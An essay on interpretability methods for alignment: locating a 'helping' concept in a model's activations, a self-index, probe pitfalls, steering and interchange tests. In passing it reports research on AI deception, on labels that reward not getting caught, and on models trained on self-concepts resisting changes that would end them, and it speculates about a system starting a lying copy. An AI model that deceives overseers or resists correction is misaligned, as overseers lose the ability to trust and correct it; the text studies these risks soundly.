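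The two kinds of vector had different effects when used for steering. Adding the present-speaker vector for fear made Claude answer a simple greeting by pleading for help, while adding the other-speaker vector for fear made it reassure the user. The other-speaker vector for anger made Claude apologise, and the present-speaker vectors most similar to that vector were those for "sorry" and "guilty". An other-speaker vector therefore seems to include the present speaker's likely reaction.

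### From emotions to helping

Extending these results to helping is conjecture. Helping is a relation between two people, while an emotion belongs to one, so a model may store helping quite differently.

The vectors from the original emotion stories were closer to the present-speaker vectors than to the other-speaker ones. This may be because a story about an angry character mostly follows that character. If helping works the same way, stories that follow the helper would evoke a pattern that the system also uses when it helps someone. That would solve only half of the first-person problem, because the pattern would be just as active when anyone else helps.

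The stories' point of view might also matter. Stories that follow the recipient could evoke a different pattern, one for somebody *else* helping, which might include the recipient's gratitude. The designer's direction would then include gratitude even if nobody in the stories said thank you. She should keep stories that follow the helper separate from stories that follow the recipient, and compare the directions they give.

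Another experiment suggests that the two points of view can also differ in content. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) asked language models to appraise emotional situations, with prompts that began either "Imagine you are a person who" or "Consider a person who". The overall arrangement of the emotions barely changed, but a few models rated distressing situations as involving less effort, unpleasantness and unfairness from the observer's point of view. These results come from the models' answers, not their activations. If helping shifts in the same way, a pattern that comes from watching others help would understate the effort and unpleasantness of helping.

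A model may also act differently from how it judges. In *ABHBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had 12 models play androids in scenes from the video game *Detroit: Become Human*. Nine chose significantly differently in the game than in a text-only version of the same dilemma. Since the game also added pictures and a longer story, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of being the one who acts.

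### Labelling what the system does

The most direct solution is to let the system act and have people label its actions. Byrnes calls this scary because the actions might be dangerous and because people can label only what they notice, so the labels cannot distinguish lying from getting caught. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he writes that penalizing lying sounds like a good idea and penalizing getting caught sounds like a bad one, although the two are the same.

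Suppose the system tells 100 lies and people detect 60. They label those 60 as dishonest and the other 40 as honest. The concept of getting caught fits all 100 labels, but the concept of lying conflicts with 40 of them, so the labels favour the wrong concept. Labels for helping would similarly favour "my supervisors will take this for helping". This is a version of the earlier rival, "what people would call helping", but it is more dangerous because the system's own actions now affect what the labellers see.

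Byrnes suggests that an AGI that wants both to be honest and to avoid getting caught might be good enough, though he considers this risky.

A designer can avoid depending on detection by telling the system what to do. If she instructs a language model to deceive someone, she already knows what label to give. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) trained probes on instructed deception and on deception that models chose without instruction, then tested each probe on the other type. It also found that what detects deception in a model does not necessarily control it.

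However, instructions introduce obedience, the correlate that misled earlier truth probes. They also can't guarantee sincerity, since a system can follow the instruction "be helpful" for many reasons.

Asking the system about itself is no more reliable. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), an experimenter added a concept to a language model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. As a control, the experimenter described a fictional model and asked whether that model had an injected thought. The language model had no evidence about the fictional one, but for injections at many layers it answered yes about as often as it did about itself. The model's reports about itself therefore don't show that it was examining its own state.

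Byrnes may be too pessimistic in thinking the designer must catch the system being sincere. A person can imagine being kind without feeling kind, and the concept of kindness is presumably active while they do. A designer could likewise have the system imagine itself carrying the suitcase because it wants the man to get upstairs. But she would have to know that the system was imagining *itself*. When a language model imagines a scene, "I" might refer only to the character who is speaking, not to the model.

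### Finding how the system represents itself

Byrnes tentatively suggests using interpretability tools to find the pattern the AGI uses to represent itself. The designer could then combine that pattern with the one for helping.

In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence that language models have such a pattern. They placed the same text in a conversation as a message from the assistant, the user or the system prompt, so that only its apparent source differed. In 13 of 25 open models, the activations for the assistant's version were distinct from those for the other two. They call this difference a *self-index*. Seven of the 13 models could also identify which messages were their own. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, gave the answer "you" a probability of 0.77 for its own messages and at most 0.07 for others. No model without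 a self-index could do this.

The researchers then edited eight directions per layer in six of these models. When they replaced the values along these directions for a model's own message with those the same text had as a user's message, the models almost entirely stopped claiming to have written it. The reverse edit made them more likely to claim a user's message. The pattern affects more than answers to questions about authorship, because similar edits also changed behaviour in a guessing game where the model's role depended on who had written a message and nobody asked it who the writer was.

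This is consistent with what Sofroniew and colleagues found, because a model could use the same emotion patterns for every speaker and separately mark which speaker it is playing.

The designer can use the self-index to check whether her candidate direction for helping, **w**, depends on who acts. If **u** is the difference that the model's own role makes to an activation, then changing the source of a message from someone else to the model changes the message's score by about **w · u**. If **w · u** is close to zero, the score barely depends on who acts.

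But a self-index marks the role that the conversation assigns, not what the model did. The text in the assistant's message didn't have to come from the model, so a forged record of helping would count as the model's own. A brain-like AGI would have no message labels, but it might have a better marker, since nearly all animals mark the signals they produce themselves. A singing cricket, for instance, suppresses its response to its own chirps. A similar mark in an AGI with a body would depend on what the AGI had caused.

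As with helping, a pattern that seems to mean "me" may instead represent something correlated with it. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a vector, found by Ackerman and Panickssery, that makes a model claim or deny having written a text. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) found that another direction with this effect works largely through a running average of how uncertain the model has been about the next word. A model would normally predict its own writing easily, so predictability could be mistaken for authorship.

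If we ask a model to examine itself, we may find yet another pattern. *When Models Examine Themselves* (2026) reports an early-layer direction that distinguishes self-examination and makes a Llama model write more introspectively. That pattern might concern the self as a topic, and a system can help someone without thinking about itself.

What "I" refers to may also be unsettled. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five open models on statements that identified "I" with one of five things: the model's weights, the running process, the model family, its goal or its preferences. The statements expressed no wishes, but each version became more likely to refuse a change that would end whatever it identified with. Hao and Ho also asked the models whether an identical copy running elsewhere was the same "I". The original models answered yes less than 1%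 of the time. Versions that identified with their weights answered yes 70% of the time, those that identified with their goal 80%, and those that identified with the running process never did.

What a preference about "my own" conduct covers could therefore depend on what the system identifies with. A system that identified with its running process might not object to starting a copy that lies on its behalf. One that identified with its goal might regard help given by any system that shares the goal as help it gave itself. The designer would have to find out what the system identifies with, and check again as it learns.

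### Making the system the helper

Even with a reliable pattern for "me", the designer needs a pattern for the system *as the helper*. The thought "I pick a man's pocket while a stranger carries his suitcase" contains both helping and an action by the system, but the stranger does the helping. A score that adds the patterns for "me" and helping, or requires both to be active, would wrongly count this thought as the system's own helping.

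She could look for it with four kinds of scene, in which either the system or a stranger acts, and the act either is or isn't helping. If A is the average activation for each kind, she would compute

c = (A[system helps] − A[system does something else]) − (A[stranger helps] − A[stranger does something else]).

If the activation is the sum of one part for helping and one for who acts, both parts cancel and c is zero. Whatever remains in c depends on the combination of helping and who acts. In practice, the stranger's other actions would have to match the system's, or c would also include the difference between them.

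Even if the result were zero, the system might still connect itself with the helping. Sofroniew and colleagues found that when a sentence mentions an emotion for each of two people and later refers back to one of them, Claude reactivates its representation of that person's emotion. A system might similarly work out who helped only when that information is needed, and an average over whole scenes could miss this.

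Training could instead make the system represent itself and others more similarly. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) fine-tuned language models to reduce the difference between their activations for prompts about themselves and prompts about someone else, then tested them for deception. Such training might help the system apply a concept learned from watching others to its own conduct. But the designer needs the distinction between "I dislike deceiving" and "I dislike deception", and this training would weaken it.

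### How people turn observed norms into their own

People turn what they observe into preferences about themselves. In Byrnes's example, someone whose friends are all wearing green lipstick comes to want to wear it too. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* attributes much of this to an innate drive that Byrnes calls Approval Reward, which makes it pleasant to think that a friend or idol thinks well of you. He argues that the drive develops into pride in one's self-image and a habit of following norms even when nobody is watching.

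Byrnes describes two ways a person can come to take pride in something, which he calls "person-first" and "desire-first". In the person-first route, a child might be proud of knowing everything about Disney princesses because the cool older children admire that. In the desire-first route, she might love the films first and later make them part of her self-image. If an AGI could follow the desire-first route, a general concept of helping might be a useful starting point. The system would first value helping wherever it occurred, and later take pride in being helpful itself.

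The designer would still need a way for the system to distinguish itself from others, because Approval Reward depends on somebody thinking about *you*. That may be easier than finding the concept "I am being helpful", since programmers can choose when a person looks at or speaks to the system.

Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. Picturing this might not deter a much more capable system, which could think of lies that nobody could detect. But people can also care about how they would look to a cartoon character, who will never catch them at anything. Byrnes has gone back and forth on whether such pride would last without occasional real disapproval, since people with unchecked power often behave badly. He suggests that programmers might be able to adjust whatever makes humans need that disapproval, but he doesn't yet know what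 that is.

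## Testing by intervention whether the model uses the pattern

The system may not use a direction that scores every scene correctly. To find out, the designer has to change the activation along that direction while the system runs and see what happens to the output. Researchers have done this mainly with language models and a few toy networks.

There are three common ways to make the change. Let z be the activation and v the candidate direction, with length one.

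- *Steering* adds a multiple of the direction: z′ = z + αv.
- *Removal* takes away the activation's component along the direction: z′ = z − (v · z)v.
- An *interchange intervention* replaces that component with the one from another input. If s is the activation for the other input, called the source, then z′ = z + (v · s − v · z)v.

In the example with three invented neurons, which responded to helping, people and the word "help", the direction was (0.8, 0, 0.6). The people waiting for a bus had the activation (0, 4, 1) and scored 0.6, while the man with the suitcase scored 6.2. An interchange that gives the bus stop scene the suitcase scene's score adds 5.6 times the direction to its activation, which becomes (4.48, 4, 4.36). This raises both the neuron for helping and the neuron for the word, so if the output changed, we could not tell which of them caused it.

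Steering shows that a direction *can* change the output, as in the steering scores of Scherbakov and colleagues, but a large α produces activations that the system would never reach on its own. Removal tests whether the output depends on the pattern. If nothing changes, the system may not use the pattern, or it may hold the same information somewhere else. A score of zero also isn't neutral, since the two scenes without helping scored 0.6 and 2.2. An interchange uses only scores that the system itself produces, and it lets the designer make a definite prediction, that the output for the bus stop should become what it would be if somebody there had helped.

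Removal can also appear to do nothing because the designer is measuring the wrong output. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) give the example of a neutral report that quotes a toxic message, which a language model might continue by writing that the platform "removed" it. They traced which internal features of Gemma 2 2B contributed to a toxicity probe's score and which contributed to the next word. Removing the features that mattered only to the probe cut its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 but never changed the next word. Removing those that mattered only to the next word changed it every time and left the average score at 101.8.

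A designer who checked only the next word might therefore dismiss a pattern that the model uses for something else. But the experiment doesn't show that the model uses the toxicity score, since removing the features that feed a probe is almost certain to lower the probe's score. To show that the model uses the pattern, she needs an output that should depend on the concept, such as the model's answer when she asks whether the message broke the platform's rules.

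### Probes that read well and change nothing

The way a designer fits a probe affects whether its direction passes such a test. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, recorded the language model Llama-2-7B's activations for 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999, and fitted linear probes to predict their birth years. For example, they then took the component along a probe's direction from the activations for someone born in the 1980s, put it into the activations for a prompt about someone born in the 1920s, and had the model complete "was born in 19". If the model uses the direction, the predicted decade should move from 2 towards 8. The loss is the average squared difference between the predicted decade and that of the person the component came from.

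They compared three directions. The first came from ordinary least squares, which minimises the squared prediction errors. The second came from *ridge regression*, which adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. The third came from *distributed alignment search*, which trains a direction directly on the results of interchanges, regardless of how well it predicts birth years.

| Direction | Error in reading the birth year | Loss after interchange | Variance of the activations along it |
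|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, no penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 |
| Ridge regression | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| Trained on interchanges | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 |

The probe without a penalty read the birth year best, but swapping along its direction left the loss at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Swapping along the ridge direction roughly halved the loss. The direction trained on interchanges was within 26° of the ridge direction and almost at right angles (85°) to the unpenalised one.

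Testing on new people would have exposed the faulty probe, because its error rose to 0.38 and the ridge probe's only to 0.28. In a second experiment, on a toy transformer that predicts a simple random process, testing on held-out data would have missed the problem, because the unpenalised probe was about ten times as accurate as the ridge probe even on that data. Yet intervening along the unpenalised probe's directions barely changed the output.

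The cause lies in how least squares sets its weights. The principal components of a set of activations are uncorrelated, so we can work out the probe's weight on each one separately. For a single component, let zⱼ be the activation of example j along it and fⱼ the birth year, both measured from their averages. The probe chooses the weight w that minimises

Σⱼ (w zⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw².

Setting the derivative to zero gives

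w = Σⱼ zⱼ fⱼ / (Σⱼ zⱼ² + λ) = c / (σ² + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples, c is the component's covariance with the birth year and σ² is its variance.

Now suppose that the component has nothing to do with birth years. With unlimited data c would be zero, but in a sample of n examples chance typically makes it about σσ_f/√n, where σ_f is the standard deviation of the birth years. Without a penalty, the typical size of the weight is therefore

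|w| ≈ (σσ_f/√n) / σ² = σ_f / (σ√n).

As σ shrinks, this weight grows without limit, so a component that hardly varies can get an enormous weight from a tiny accidental covariance. With a penalty, the divisor is always at least λ/n, so the weight shrinks towards zero along with σ.

Two hypothetical components illustrate the size of the effect. Let n = 8,000, σ_f = 1 and λ = 10,000 (the penalty that worked best on Llama-2-7B), so λ/n = 1.25.

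| Component | σ | c | Weight without penalty | Weight with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related to birth year | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Unrelated and nearly constant | 0.01 | 0.00011 | 1.1 | 0.00009 |

Without the penalty, the unrelated component gets more than four times the weight of the related one. In Llama-2-7B, 3,976 of the 4,096 components could be unrelated in this sense, because their covariance with birth year was within three standard errors of zero. The problem can also arise without sampling error. In the toy transformer, Emneby and colleagues fitted the main probes to every possible input up to a certain length, and the formula still magnified whatever small covariances remained.

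The variances also help explain why the swaps had no effect. A swap moves the activation only as far as two people naturally differ along the direction. The standard deviation was about 0.14 along the unpenalised direction and 2.0 along the ridge direction, so swaps along the unpenalised direction were much smaller. A larger change might have had some effect, but it would have tested activations that the model never has. Emneby and colleagues also searched all combinations of the 100 components with the most weight in the unpenalised probe and found none that moved the prediction.

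A very large penalty makes each of the probe's weights proportional to c, and for yes-or-no labels this gives the probe the same direction as the difference in means. A difference in means therefore avoids the blow-up altogether. But on Llama-2-7B the swaps worked best with a moderate penalty and worse with a very large one, so a difference in means may not be the best choice either for a designer looking for helping. She could try several penalties and keep the one whose swaps work best. The results cover only one language model and a quantity on a continuous scale, and Emneby and colleagues leave open whether they extend to the logistic probes that most researchers use for yes-or-no concepts.

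### Steering what a model prefers

Sofroniew and colleagues tested something closer to the designer's purpose than birth years, namely whether the emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 affect the model's preferences. They wrote 64 activities, from explaining science in simple terms to helping someone defraud the elderly, and asked the model to choose one from each of the 4,032 ordered pairs. From these choices they calculated an Elo rating for each activity, as chess federations do for players. They also measured how strongly each vector was active while the model read each activity. The activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the ratings at 0.71, and that of the "hostile" vector at −0.74.

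They then steered with 35 of the vectors, adding each one only at the words that described half of the activities. Steering with "blissful" raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across the 35 vectors, the correlation between how well a vector had predicted the ratings and how far steering moved them was 0.85.

The result is encouraging for Byrnes's plan, since adding a pleasant emotion to an activity made the model more likely to choose it. But the choice of layer matters. The "blissful" and "hostile" vectors predicted preferences about equally well in all layers, but steering with them had a strong effect only in the middle ones. A designer who picked the layer where helping was easiest to detect might attach valence to a copy of the pattern that doesn't influence choices.

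The experiment is weaker evidence about what each vector means. Vectors for more pleasant emotions tended to predict preferences better, with a correlation of 0.76, so much of the 0.85 may come from pleasantness alone. If someone had mislabelled the "content" vector as "blissful", the experiment probably wouldn't have revealed the mistake.

Some ratings may also have risen partly because steering interfered with the model's reading of the activities. In a separate test, Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to describe the activities while they steered it. With "blissful" at a strength of 0.3, it described defrauding elderly people as "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the strength they had used when measuring preferences, it wrote about brightening someone's day and no longer mentioned fraud.

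### Correlates can steer too

Something correlated with the target can pass a steering test meant for the target. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) studies two concepts that are easy to define separately. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and a conclusion is plausible, as the term is used here, if it is true in the real world. "All canines are cats, and all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats" is valid but implausible. Without step-by-step reasoning, the language model Qwen2.5-32B correctly classified every valid argument with a plausible conclusion, but only 61% of valid arguments with an implausible one.

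The direction for each concept was a difference in means. In the two models examined most closely, the cosine between the validity and plausibility directions was 0.48 to 0.64, compared with −0.17 to 0.13 between validity and two control concepts. Steering with the plausibility direction at certain late layers often reversed the models' judgements of validity, and steering with the validity direction likewise reversed their judgements of plausibility. A designer who wanted validity but had found plausibility could therefore see judgements of validity change and wrongly conclude that she had the right direction.

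This is unsurprising, because if two directions have a cosine of 0.6, adding one unit of the first also moves the activation 0.6 units along the second. The direction for helping plus thanks, u + w, has a cosine of 0.71 with the direction for helping, so it should steer almost as well.

The overlap might also reflect a confusion in the model itself. Across models and prompts, the bias towards plausible conclusions was stronger when the directions were more similar. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that this comes from the training data, because most valid arguments that people write down also have true premises. People who write about help also tend to write about thanks, so a system could confuse the two in the same way, however carefully the designer chose her examples.

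The similarity of the directions can't fully explain the bias, though. When Qwen2.5-32B reasoned step by step, its bias fell from 0.35 to 0.10 (0 means that plausibility has no effect), yet across the models such reasoning did not significantly change how similar the directions were. Bertolazzi and colleagues also partly reversed the confusion. They subtracted the average activation during plausibility judgements from the average during validity judgements and added 1.5 times the result to the model's activations. This reduced the bias to 0.07 and left the accuracy about the same.

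In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how much steering one concept disturbs others. They generated sentences with known values for four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. For each value, such as "past tense", they picked the sparse-autoencoder feature that tracked it best in two small language models. Most of these features responded specifically to one concept. The researchers then set one feature at a time to five times its highest normal activation and used probes on the last layer to see which concepts changed.

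Their *selectivity* score divides the effect on the feature's own value by the sum of the effects on all values of the other three concepts. The averages ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model and the type of autoencoder, so the unrelated effects added up to more than the intended one. But that sum covers seven to nine values, and the average effect on each was smaller than the intended effect. With eight values, a score of 0.5 means that the unrelated values moved, on average, a quarter as much as the target.

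Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once and found that the joint effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects. This additivity is not evidence that either feature is selective. Suppose that one feature adds 2 to helping and 1 to thanks, and another adds 0.5 to helping and 2 to thanks. Together they add 2.5 to helping and 3 to thanks, so their effects are perfectly additive even though each feature also changes the other's concept.

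The exact scores may not apply to directions from contrast sets, and the pushes were extreme. Still, a designer who steers with a candidate direction for helping should also record any changes in thanks, obedience and tone.

### When the intervention itself misleads

Interchanges use scores that occur naturally, but they can still produce the right output by a route that the model never normally takes. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, demonstrate this with a toy network. Its input x produces three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and its output is

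y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

The third unit carries the signal. The first unit varies with the input but is *disconnected*, because the output does not depend on it. The second could affect the output but is *dormant*, because it is always zero.

The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the disconnected unit with the dormant one. With an input of 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1). An interchange along this direction from an input of 5 changes them to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if its input had been 5, even though the interchange did not change the unit that carries the signal. Variation in the disconnected unit activated the dormant one.

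Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in the language model GPT-2 Small. The model is given a sentence saying that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave a bottle of milk to someone, and should name Mary as the recipient. They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that carries the order of the two names, in a part of the eighth layer that earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. Swapping the activation along this direction weakened the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. After they removed the direction's disconnected component, the swap weakened the preference by 13.5%. Swapping the activation of the whole part strengthened it by 8%.

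A direction in the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output, behaved very differently. Swapping along it reduced the preference by 140.7%, so the model usually preferred the wrong name. After a similar removal, the reduction was 127.5%. The researchers therefore recommend searching in the residual stream and checking the result in other ways.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this test would also reject good directions. In the toy network, the third unit is obviously the right answer, but its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping with the remainder alone changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5.

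This calculation depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. If we scale it back to length one, the swap gives 5. The misleading direction then gives 5 too, because its remainder points the same way. So we can't use the toy network to show that the test distinguishes good directions from bad ones. Makelov and colleagues call the network's labels artificial, since a different choice of axes would make the misleading direction look like the faithful one. Their evidence comes from GPT-2, where the two kinds of direction gave different results.

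Wu and colleagues are not convinced by that evidence either. The misleading direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a shift too small to change the answer still matters, because several components often share a task and three of this strength could change the answer together. In another experiment, on factual knowledge, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction may simply make the model return the source's answer, and they recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones.

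The designer would want to avoid such a direction whether or not "illusion" is the right word for it. On ordinary inputs, its score in the toy network comes entirely from the disconnected unit. If she attached valence to it, the system's motives would depend on a quantity that its predictions ignore. That quantity could drift away from the concept as the system learned, and no prediction error would correct it. Copying natural scores doesn't prevent the problem, since the swap gave the dormant unit a value of 2, which no input produces. Emneby and colleagues rely partly on such copying as a safeguard, but they also worked in the residual stream, where the danger is smaller.

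Interchange tests become meaningless if the designer may look for the concept in any form. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) considered interchanges that pass the activation through a reversible non-linear function, swap some of the resulting numbers, and convert the activation back. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, including that different inputs always produce different activations, some such function makes any network that solves a task appear to follow any chosen algorithm for it. In experiments on the same kind of name task, these interchanges reached 100% accuracy even on language models with random weights. Those models cannot do the task, so the function had supplied the structure they lacked.

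Linear maps came close to that result only in a fully trained model. A designer who searches only for directions is therefore less likely to be misled by a successful search, though she could miss a concept that the system stores in another form. She can also run the same search on an untrained copy of the system. If that search succeeds too, success on the trained system is no evidence that it has learned the concept.

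### Effects that only helping would have

Even with all these precautions, the test could show that the system uses a pattern without showing whether the pattern stands for helping or for being thanked. Preferences are a poor way to decide between the two. In the ratings from Sofroniew and colleagues, comforting someone who is struggling scored 2,355 and being thanked for help scored 2,334, so adding either pattern to an activity might well make it more attractive.

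The designer needs outputs that the two concepts affect differently, and the system's predictions about what happens next are good candidates. Helping usually leads to thanks, and thanks are evidence of helping, so she has to choose scenes where neither is true, like those in the table.

| Scene that receives the swap | Prediction to measure | If the direction is helping | If it is being thanked |
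|---|---|---|---|
| An old man thanks everyone who passes, whatever they do. A stranger stops beside him and his suitcase at the foot of the stairs. | The suitcase is soon at the top | More likely | No change |
| A man is asleep on a bench, and rain is falling on his suitcase. A stranger stops beside it. | The stranger says "You're welcome" | No change | More likely |

In the first scene, the system couldn't tell from thanks whether the stranger had helped. In the second, the stranger may move the suitcase out of the rain, but the sleeping man won't thank him.

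She also needs two sources for the swaps, one that shows helping without thanks, such as the man who silently clears his neighbour's snow, and one that shows thanks without helping, such as the customer who thanks the dishonest salesman. As before, let helping add u to an activation and thanks add w. If the scene that receives the swap contains neither helping nor thanks, the interchange formula gives the following changes.

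| Candidate direction | Swap from the silent favour | Swap from the thanked salesman |
|---|---|---|
| Helping, u | u | Nothing |
| Being thanked, w | Nothing | w |
| A mixture, 0.8u + 0.6w | 0.64u + 0.48w | 0.48u + 0.36w |

If a direction represents helping, using the silent favour as the source should make the suitcase more likely to reach the top, and using the salesman should change neither prediction. The mixture fails this test in two ways. With the silent favour as the source, the stranger becomes more likely to say "You're welcome" to a sleeping man. With the salesman, who helped nobody, the suitcase becomes more likely to go up the stairs. Ordinary steering with the mixture would also have made the suitcase go up, so the designer might have stopped testing before finding these failures.

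The test doesn't require the system to use language. A system that predicts video would show the suitcase's predicted location, and the designer could measure the predicted sound of a reply in the same way. Real patterns won't be exactly at right angles, so she should compare the sizes of the effects and repeat the test on many scenes. She would need different scenes to rule out the other rivals. For obedience, for example, she could use a scene in which a manager has ordered a clerk to shred a family's asylum file. Swapping in the helping pattern should raise the predicted chance that the file survives, and swapping in the obedience pattern should lower it.

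The same approach might even separate helping from "what people would call helping", which no set of human labels can do. In the example of the adviser and the widow's savings, suppose the auditors praise every fund they see. Swapping in the pattern for helping should raise the system's forecast of how much money the widow will have in ten years, while swapping in the pattern for "what people would call helping" should change only what the system expects people to say. The designer doesn't have to know whether any real adviser helped, because she only needs to see which forecast changed. But she has to read the forecast of the money itself, because if she reads a forecast of the widow's bank statement, she can't distinguish a real gain from a forged statement.
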